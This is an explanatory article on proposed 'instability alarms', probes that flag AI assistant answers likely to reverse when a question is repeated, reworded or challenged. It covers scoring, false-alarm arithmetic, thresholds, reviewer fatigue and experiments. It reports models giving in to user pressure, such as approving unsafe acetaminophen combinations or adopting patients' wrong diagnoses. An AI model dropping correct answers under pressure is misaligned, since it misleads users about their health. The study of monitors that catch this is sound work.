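# Alarms for unstable answers in AI assistants

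## What an instability alarm is and who would receive it

An instability alarm is a proposed safety feature for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The large language models behind these assistants sometimes reverse their answer when the user repeats the question, rewords it or expresses doubt. The alarm would read signals inside the model as it answers and flag answers that are likely to be reversed in this way. Whether assistants should have one depends on how often it would be right and what people or systems would do when it went off.

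Suppose a user with a cold asks an assistant whether they can take a cold remedy and a headache tablet together. Both contain acetaminophen, also called paracetamol. The assistant confidently says yes. When the user types "Are you sure?", it says no, because the two doses add up and too much acetaminophen can severely injure the liver. The user gave no new information between the two answers. A user who didn't ask again would have acted on the wrong answer.

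The case is invented, but researchers have tested something close to it. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 health conversations in which a user presses for approval of something unsafe, including a group about overlapping acetaminophen products. In one conversation from that group, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice for three turns, then agreed with the user, who had cited outside material and demanded agreement. The model's instructions had told it to ignore the user's opinions.

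A flag on the first yes would have had to appear before the user typed "Are you sure?", so it could not have used the second answer. It would not have needed any knowledge of pharmacology either, because it only has to predict how this particular model would respond if the question came up again. The computation that produced the yes may already contain traces of that response. The flag would not show which answer is right, since the change corrects an error in the cold-remedy case but introduced one with GPT-OSS-120B.

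### Unstable answers, and what they are not

An answer is unstable if its substance would probably change when someone repeated the question, reworded it, or challenged the answer without new evidence. An actual change of this sort is a reversal. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. In *PSF-Med* (2026), rewording a question about a chest X-ray changed the answer from Google's medical model MedGemma 4B. It answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and no when asked about a collapsed lung, which is the same thing.

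Repeating a question, rewording it and challenging the answer do not always produce the same reversals. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave models identical trial evidence and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. Most of the disagreement between the two versions also appeared when they asked the positive version twice. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, switched off random variation in the replies. Repeating a question then hardly changed accuracy in their control run, while telling the model "You are wrong" lowered it markedly. A signal that predicts one kind of reversal may therefore miss another.

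An alarm also needs a rule for deciding whether two answers have the same substance. Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each implies the other. This rule is sensible but strict. Their method counted "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

An instability alarm will tend to miss a stable error, one the assistant makes every time, such as approving the two acetaminophen products however the user asks. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, an expert graded thirty answers to each of thirty questions on orthodontic radiology. ChatGPT got seven questions right all thirty times and four wrong all thirty times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen extra answers per question and found that as models grow, stable errors stay about as common or become slightly more common, while other errors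 become much rarer.

Step-by-step reasoning, which many current models do before they reply, seems to have the same effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same two models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also made errors rarer overall, but the remaining errors are harder to detect by asking the question again.

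Terms in this area can be misleading. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question nine times and used "self-consistency" to mean the share of runs that gave the correct answer. A model that gave the same wrong answer all nine times would score zero.

Instability also differs from expressed doubt. An assistant that says "Probably not, but check with a pharmacist" every time is giving a hedged but stable answer, whereas the yes about the cold remedy was confident and unstable. Even the model's internal probabilities can indicate confidence in an answer that another run would contradict. Althoubi cites a study in which answers that disagreed with the majority had about as wide a probability margin as those that agreed with it.

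An assistant should sometimes change its answer. If the user adds that the second box also lists paracetamol, and the assistant changes its yes to a no, it has responded properly to evidence. It is not always so clear whether the user has supplied evidence. A remark that "articles online" disagree, which is the kind of pressure Joy and Farhan apply in their fourth turn, is hardly evidence compared with a pasted drug label. A model can also follow supplied evidence too readily. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) substitutes other treatments, some of them toxic, into medical evidence, and reports that models respond to the toxic versions much as they do to the ordinary ones.

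When someone asks how much acetaminophen it would take to poison a relative, the request itself is dangerous, so a misuse monitor should fire. But a model may refuse that request the same way every time, which gives an instability alarm no reason to fire.

### What the alarm would read

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the conversation so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Suppose the reply about the two medicines has a 60% probability of opening with "Yes" and a 40% probability of opening with "No", and the software picks at random in those proportions. Two users who send the same message will then get opposite openings 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). With a 95 to 5 split, the figure is 9.5%. If the software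 always picked the most likely token, both users would get "Yes" in either case, and they couldn't tell from the replies whether the answer was a near tie or settled.

Each token also shapes what follows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, describe the process as a loop:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)) and p(t) = g(h(t))

Here h(t) is the model's internal state at step t, x(t) is the token chosen, and p(t) is the set of probabilities for the next token. Once "Yes" is in the text, the following sentences build on it, so a small early difference can lead to a different answer. Chen and colleagues use "instability" more narrowly to mean abrupt shifts in these probabilities within a single reply. They find that some of these shifts are self-corrections that end in a right answer.

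The internal state consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Outsiders often cannot see them. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI exposed neither its activations nor its probabilities, so they had to work from repeated answers alone. Only those who run the model can use an alarm that reads activations, whether they are the developer or an institution with its own copy of a model whose weights are public.

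A probe turns activations into a prediction. It is a small classifier, and in its simplest, linear form it multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D

He and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, at the last token in every layer. They labelled each turn by whether the model changed its answer on the next turn, then fitted the probe's weights on 80% of the labelled turns and tested it on the rest. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reads activations even earlier, after the question but before the first word of the reply, to predict whether the answer will be correct. This timing matters because most assistants display their text as they produce it, and an early enough flag can stop an answer before the user sees it.

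*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cautions that a probe can find information in the activations whether or not the model uses it. A probe that predicts reversals well on one set of questions has found a correlation that may not hold on another. Asking the question several times and comparing the answers is more direct. Farquhar and colleagues use ten answers, which is a lot of computing for every turn of a busy assistant, while a probe needs only the reply already being generated.

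### How to score an alarm

A probe produces a score, and the alarm fires when that score is above a threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns are unstable, and the alarm flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 stable turns.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all turns that are unstable | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of unstable turns that the alarm flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
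| False positive rate | Share of stable turns that the alarm flags | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% |

A lower threshold catches more unstable turns and also flags more stable ones.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to swap. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate, an established interaction checker, on 84 intensive care patients. The comparison covered two severity labels, D (consider changing therapy) and X (avoid the combination). Both systems assigned D to 44 patients, UpToDate alone to 10 and ChatGPT-5 alone to 19. With UpToDate as the reference, ChatGPT-5 identified 44 of the 54 D patients, a sensitivity of 81.5%, and 44 of its 63 D labels were correct, a precision of 69.8%.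 The paper swaps these two figures. The unit of counting matters at least as much. UpToDate placed only 80 of ChatGPT-5's 726 individual alerts in either category, so about 11% were right when counted by alert rather than by patient.

Many experiments instead report the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a signal gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Tan and colleagues used it to measure how well disagreement among repeated answers separates errors from correct replies. For one Llama model on science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied from run to run and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were stable. A probe trained to recognise errors had an AUROC of 0.79 on the stable ones. A probe trained to predict reversals would have had no stable errors among its positive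 examples, so there is little reason to expect it to find them.

### Four things to do with a flag

Designing an alarm policy means choosing a signal and its threshold, what unit to flag (a sentence, a turn or a whole conversation), who receives the flag and what happens next. For an assistant, there are four main responses to a flag, and the available evidence is relevant to each in a different way.

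The system can recheck an answer without alerting the user. It holds back its "yes" about the cold remedy, rephrases the question or looks up the label, and shows the user only the result. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes using disagreement among repeated answers as this kind of safety gate. A false alarm uses computing and causes a short delay, but requires nobody's attention. However, a recheck by the same model will mostly confirm a stable error, so a second model may be worth the expense. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

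The effect of a recheck also depends on what it adds to the question. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about over-the-counter medicines. Supplying drug facts made all eight more accurate. A checklist made all eight better at identifying ambiguous cases but made four less accurate overall. GPT-5.4-mini fell to 30.9%, below the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering yes. For silent rechecks, the most relevant evidence is tests of monitors at a fixed threshold and the practice of AI developers. Studies of hospital alerts are much less relevant, since no person sees the flag in a silent recheck.

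A passive mark is a note beside the answer warning that it may change if the question is asked again. The user is free to ignore it. He and colleagues suggest roughly this kind of alert, given in advance so that users can rephrase the question, ask for clarification or run it again. The user with the cold would at least have a reason to check the box, but would still have to find out which answer is right. The closest evidence comes from experiments with people who see warnings about an AI's answer.

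An interruption is a stronger alarm that makes the user acknowledge the warning before continuing. Hospital prescribing software has long used interruptions to warn of drug interactions. Clinicians often override these alerts, dismissing them and proceeding, sometimes rightly. People can also become less responsive after many alarms, especially false or unhelpful ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is the richest evidence from real use, but it is indirect because the users are trained clinicians and the alerts usually concern a risk to the patient, whereas an instability alarm concerns the reliability of the assistant giving the advice.

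The last option is a log entry, which goes to the developer or to an institution such as a hospital that offers the assistant to its patients. It doesn't help the user with the cold. The people who read the log can learn little from one flagged answer about acetaminophen, but several hundred would point to a weakness on double dosing. The developer could then correct the weakness, or the hospital could send such questions to a pharmacist. The closest evidence on this option is how developers already monitor deployed models.

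## What the arithmetic says about false alarms

An alarm can catch nearly every unstable answer and still be wrong most of the times it fires. This happens when unstable answers are rare, because flagging even a small share of the stable answers can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 turns, 50 are unstable and 950 are stable. An alarm with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 45 of the unstable turns and 95 of the stable ones. It fires 140 times and is correct 45 times, a precision of 32%.

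Users care more about wrong answers than about unstable ones. Suppose half of the 50 unstable answers are wrong, along with 4% of the 950 stable ones. That makes 25 + 38 = 63 wrong answers. If the alarm is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers within each group, it flags on average 22.5 of the wrong unstable answers and 3.8 of the wrong stable ones. About 19% of the 140 alarms then mark a wrong answer, and the alarm catches about 42% of all wrong answers.

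In the second setting, a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%. In the table, the first setting is labeled "sensitive" and the second "strict".

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable turns flagged, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Stable turns flagged, of 950 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Total alarms | 140 | 39.5 |
| Precision | 32% | 76% |
| Wrong answers flagged, of 63 | 26.3 | 15.4 |
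| Share of alarms that mark a wrong answer | 19% | 39% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 42% | 24% |

The strict alarm is right about three times out of four, but it misses three quarters of the wrong answers. A better probe would help only up to a point, because even a perfect instability alarm, which would flag exactly the 50 unstable turns, would catch only 25 of the 63 wrong answers (40%). The sensitive alarm reaches 42% only because some of its false alarms flag wrong answers that were stable.

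Even so, a flag from the sensitive alarm is informative, because 19% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 6.3% of answers across all turns. But a user who checks flagged answers will find that about four out of five are right, and may conclude that the alarm is broken.

### Why laboratory precision does not carry over

These results depend heavily on the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by AI agents, recalculates precision for any base rate π with this formula:

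precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Applied to the two invented alarms, it gives:

| Base rate of unstable turns | Precision, sensitive alarm | Precision, strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 38% |
| 5% | 32% | 76% |
| 20% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of stable and unstable answers, the sensitive alarm's precision would therefore be 90%, nearly three times its value in the invented traffic. The AUROC would not reveal the drop because, unlike precision, it does not depend on the base rate, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) also points out. Computer security teams have struggled with this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists the rarity of real attacks as one of the main causes of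 alert fatigue.

If a probe gives its score as a probability, that score also needs correcting for the share of unstable answers in real use. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a rule for this, which is simplest to state in odds. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of stable and unstable answers gives an answer an 80% chance of being unstable, or odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of answers in real use are unstable, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. The rule assumes that only the mix of stable and unstable answers has changed, so unstable answers in real use must resemble those in the training set.

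### False alarms over a whole conversation

A user experiences a conversation rather than a single turn. Let p be the false positive rate per turn and n the number of stable turns. If false alarms on different turns are independent, the chance of getting through all n without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates the chance of at least one false alarm when the false-alarm rate is 5% per stable turn. The chance is 22.6% over five stable turns, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. For the sensitive alarm, the chance over ten stable turns is 65%, and for the strict one it is just under 10%.

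Independence is a doubtful assumption because the turns of a conversation share a topic and much of their text. A probe that reacts to drug names, for example, may misfire repeatedly in the same conversation. Gao shows that without this assumption, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation lies between p and the smaller of 1 and np. For ten turns at 5%, that means between 5% and 50%. The chance is 5% if one conversation in twenty has a false alarm on every turn and the rest have none, and 50% if half the conversations have exactly one and the rest have none. Both cases average half a false alarm per conversation.

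Holding the false alarm rate to 0.5% per turn guarantees that at most 5% of stable ten-turn conversations contain a false alarm, however the false alarms on different turns depend on each other. At rates this low, even probes with a high AUROC may catch few cases, as Gao found in tests.

The designer also needs enough data to know that the limit holds. One method is to score each of m independent stable conversations by its highest-scoring turn, then set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The threshold is too low only if every conversation in the sample falls in the lowest-scoring 95% of all stable conversations, which has probability 0.95^m. Gao calculates that this probability drops below 5% once m reaches 59. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 conversations.

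A monitor that checks smaller units of an answer has more chances to raise a false alarm. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, considers a monitor that checks each step of a model's reasoning. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, only 77% of solutions reach the sixth step without a false alarm.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the corrected probability that an answer is unstable. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost of q × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

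q ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Doctors reason in a similar way about biopsies. In the example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

For an assistant, we can count the harm of one false alarm, a moment's distraction, as 1 unit. In casual chat about films, missing an unstable answer might also do 1 unit of harm, so the threshold is 50%. In dosing advice, a miss might do 200 units, so the threshold is about 0.5%. The next table adds a case in between and gives the total harm from four policies over the 1,000 invented turns, with the lowest in bold.

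| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | No alarm | Strict alarm | Sensitive alarm | Flag every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (casual chat) | 50% | 50 | **29.5** | 100 | 950 |
| 20 (travel plans) | 4.8% | 1,000 | 409.5 | **195** | 950 |
| 200 (dosing advice) | 0.5% | 10,000 | 4,009.5 | 1,095 | **950** |

In casual chat, the sensitive alarm is worse than no alarm. For dosing advice, flagging everything is the best of the four options, because an average turn already has a 5% chance of being unstable, which is ten times the threshold. A developer could therefore check every dosing answer routinely. No single threshold suits both uses, so a general assistant would have to recognise what a question is about before deciding whether to flag the answer. *Removable Defects* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

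A miss should be weighted by the harm that a flag would have prevented, which is usually much less than the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does 800 units of harm, half the unstable answers are wrong, and half the users who see a flag go on to find the right answer, then flagging an unstable answer prevents 200 units of harm on average.

Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied drug alerts from prescribing software in Massachusetts clinics. An expert panel estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event, and that 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the events prevented. By these estimates, there were about 55 alerts per event prevented in that 10% and about 745 in the rest, so the clinics could have dropped most of the alerts and kept most of the benefit.

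A correct flag also has a cost if someone has to check the answer. Elkan's full formula accounts for this by replacing C_miss with the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct flag. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) gives an example in which a language model assigns support tickets to teams. Sending a ticket to the wrong team costs 5, and asking a person to sort it costs 1 whether or not the model was right. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + (5 − 1)), so a person should sort any ticket that the model has more than a 20% chance of sending to the wrong team.

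Even a silent recheck can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Theron tested this on four small open models solving mathematics problems. After a chosen step, Theron inserted a note that put the model's confidence at either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. In one version, Theron also instructed the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%.

Under those instructions, the low rating raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate after a faulty step from 16.6% to 32.5%. After a sound step, it cut the share of correct final answers from 76.2% to 53.4%. The gain is 15.9 points and the loss 22.8, so doubt helps on balance only if the share of flags that mark a real error is above:

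22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 59%

In Theron's tests, this break-even figure ranged from 20.5% to 81.4% across the four models, each tested with and without the extra instruction. Only 19% of the sensitive alarm's flags mark a wrong answer, which is below all eight figures. For the strict alarm, the share is 39%, which is above three of them. The comparison is rough because Theron flagged single steps in problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Still, it suggests that telling a model it may be wrong is a risky way to recheck an answer. Looking up the cold remedy's label would be safer.

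### When reviewers run out of attention

In the cost table, the 950th false alarm is no worse than the first. This is unrealistic if one person, such as a developer's employee reading logs or a clinician at work, has to deal with all of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes a sample in which clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders and 1,000 drug alerts a year.

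The simplest model of limited attention is a time budget. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), V is the number of items to review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip or skim items. If a share p of the items contain errors and reviewers detect a share d of those, V × p × (1 − d) errors get through. The institution sees only the V × p × d errors its reviewers caught, so a rising number of misses can go unnoticed. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, a smaller share of which are valid.

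Reviewers can catch many more errors when they spend more time on each item. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts with planted errors by looking up lines in company statements. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Suppose a reviewer of flagged answers performed in the same way and could make 360 lookups. The strict alarm raises 40 flags, so the reviewer could make nine lookups for each, enough to find all 15 wrong answers among them. The sensitive alarm raises 140 flags, which include 26 wrong answers, but the reviewer would have fewer than three lookups for each and would find at most 13. The sensitive alarm would therefore lead to fewer corrections, even if the reviewer never tired. A reviewer who can see the scores could avoid much of this loss by starting with the highest-scoring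 flags.

Human reviewers may also get worse as they go on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of an AI coding agent. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, is 50% reliable by the 50th and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that an automated guard had scored for risk. As the guard sends a larger share of actions for review, safety rises and then falls, because the guard lets dangerous actions through itself if it sends too few, and the tired reviewer approves them if it sends too many. With C = 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer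 saw everything.

Turan says clearly that this result comes from a model and is not a finding about people. The curve bends because the formula is based on the assumption that reliability falls with load. The 64% figure is also no guide for an instability alarm, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous.

The formula is still useful for finding when extra alarms would backfire. Assume that wrong answers are spread evenly through the queue and that reliability is the chance of spotting one. With C = 25, the reviewer finds about 14 or 15 wrong answers among the strict alarm's flags and 12 among the sensitive alarm's. With C = 50, the reviewer finds between 15 and 16 with either alarm. With C = 100, the reviewer finds 15 with the strict alarm and 23 with the sensitive one. Whether more alarms help therefore depends on the capacity C, which a developer would have to measure.

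The threshold could also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulated experts, who warm up before they tire and recover only between sessions. In one set of image-recognition tasks, their accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and then falls towards 40–50%. A system that tracked the expert's workload when deciding which images to hand over was more accurate than systems that assumed constant performance. An alarm that feeds a review queue could similarly raise its threshold as the queue grows.

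An individual user who sees passive marks may stop believing them because of false alarms, even with no queue to work through and only one or two marks in ten turns at the sensitive alarm's overall rate. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) includes this effect in a model of weather warnings, where the share of people who comply depends on the warning threshold and hence on the rate of false alarms. For the invented alarms, the sensitive one loses its advantage if users heed its flags less than 58% as often as they heed the strict alarm's (15.4 / 26.3 = 0.58).

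It is unclear how much false alarms discourage people from heeding later warnings. According to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), some studies of weather warnings support this cry-wolf effect and others dispute it. In one experiment, the effect was so small that the researchers found no evidence that fewer false alarms would significantly improve compliance.

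## Experiments on how often assistants change their answers

In the invented examples above, 5% of answers were unstable. In experiments, assistants changed from about 5% to more than 40% of their answers, depending on the model, the questions and what the user did after the first answer.

### Asking the same question again

Early chatbots could be very inconsistent on medical questions. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of research on planning cancer treatment, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. It also cites a study on head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time.

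A model's test score can stay steady while its answers change. *Performance of large language models* tested three older models five times on a 335-question practice exam in radiation and cancer biology. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on every attempt, but from one attempt to the next it changed its response to between 21% and 33% of the questions. Each time, 20 to 25 of those changes corrected a wrong answer.

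Current models are steadier but still vary a lot. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked twelve models 226 questions about satellite images and land use, three times each. The six leading models each answered 11 to 28 of the questions (5% to 12%) correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 13 questions, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna did it on 100 (44%).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

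Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random gets four tries in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. But a model that always failed one particular question in 12% of the families, and no others, would score about the same. Those failures would be stable, so we can't tell from the family score alone how many failures an instability alarm could catch. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

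### Rewording the question or adding irrelevant text

Rewording a question usually changes more answers than repeating it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the chance was 17.2% with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. An alarm trained only on repeated questions would therefore underestimate how often users who phrase things differently get different answers.

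New wording can also change the tone of an answer without changing its substance. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm in four framings that differed in perspective and emotional tone. When the text expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases but did not switch between treatments. Whether this hedging counts as a change depends on the alarm's rule for comparing answers. No framing consistently brought a model closer to the expert consensus.

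Even text that has nothing to do with the question can change the answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it. For each question i, they calculated Δᵢ, the change in the share of correct answers, and then averaged its size over all N questions:

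instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Suppose the nonsense lowers accuracy on one question from 90% to 50% and raises it on another from 50% to 90%. Average accuracy stays at 70%, but instability is 40%. Random sampling alone produces some differences, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of that noise.

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests, and its instability was at most 4.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its instability was 11.3%. Its accuracy fell by an average of 53 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

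These results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on one test from 4.3% to 1.3%, so assistants that reason by default are probably steadier. But made-up words may be a mild test. A history of unrelated questions and answers caused more instability in GPT-5.4 than made-up words did, and such a history is closer to a long chat in which the user keeps changing the subject.

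Different models changed their answers on different questions. On two of the tests, the average correlation between models' changes was 0.00. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) similarly reports that when patients' accounts contradicted objective data, GPT-5 changed its answer in nine cases, and in five of them three other leading models all stayed correct. A developer therefore can't compile a list of fragile questions with one model and use it for another, which is a reason to read signals from the model that is answering.

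Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty without the nonsense predicted how its answers would change. This uncertainty was somewhat related to the size of the changes, with a rank correlation of 0.21 when they measured the two on separate samples. It was almost unrelated to whether accuracy rose or fell.

### Telling the model it is wrong

He et al. asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short challenge nine times in a row, with no new information. The table gives accuracy on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, at the first turn and at the later turn where accuracy was lowest.

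| Challenge | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

In a control run of 500 of the questions without challenges, Gemini's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenges caused most of the loss.

They also tried adding a reworded version of the question to the challenge. With "You are wrong" and a rewording, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on MathQA, while GPT-4o fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. All these models are old, and the study reports no error bars, so its numbers are a poor guide to current assistants. Its method for describing repeated challenges is still useful.

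The method is a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The answer is either right or wrong. At each challenge, a right answer becomes wrong with probability p_TF and a wrong answer becomes right with probability p_FT. If a is the accuracy now, the accuracy after the next challenge is:

a(next) = (1 − p_TF) × a + p_FT × (1 − a)

Accuracy stops changing when as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, or a × p_TF = (1 − a) × p_FT. Solving for a gives:

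long-run accuracy = p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT)

Suppose each challenge turns 10% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. A model that starts at 40% accuracy loses 4 percentage points and gains 3, so it falls to 39%. After many challenges, its accuracy settles at 5 / (10 + 5) = 33.3%. Accuracy then stays constant, but each challenge still changes about one answer in fifteen, with 3.3% of all answers going from right to wrong and another 3.3% from wrong to right. A developer estimating the base rate for an alarm would have to count these reversals directly, because they may not show up in accuracy.

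He and colleagues estimated that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy would fall to 25.8% in the long run if it were repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" By the formula, this means Gemini was about 2.9 times as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The estimate goes well beyond the data, since accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the nine challenges they sent.

Challenges can also raise accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-4.1-nano first scored about 10% and gained roughly 2 points after being challenged. When nine in ten answers are wrong, a model that corrects even a small share of them by luck can gain more right answers than it loses. He and colleagues show that random guessing could produce a similar rise, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned better the second time.

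The losses are usually larger than the gains. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged a Qwen and a Llama model once per question. Qwen abandoned 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while Llama abandoned 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. If Qwen's rates held over many challenges, its accuracy would settle at 12.5 / (41.8 + 12.5) = 23%, regardless of where it started.

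### Patients who push back

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases rewritten as patients' first-person accounts. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted for three turns on a belief about the cause without adding any symptoms. The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or an invented disease.

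When the patient's belief was wrong, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations on average. It adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% and moved to some other diagnosis in 19.5%. Most changes came on the first turn of pushback. The rate of agreement also depended on how the patient argued, and was 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of doctors dismissing them.

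The two newest commercial models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were less likely to adopt the patient's suggestions. They adopted a plausible alternative diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, and an invented disease in 0% and 2.8%, compared with 50.0% for an invented disease with the open model Gemma-3-27B. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, usually to something the patient had not suggested. A safety test that checks only whether a model agrees with the patient would miss most of these changes.

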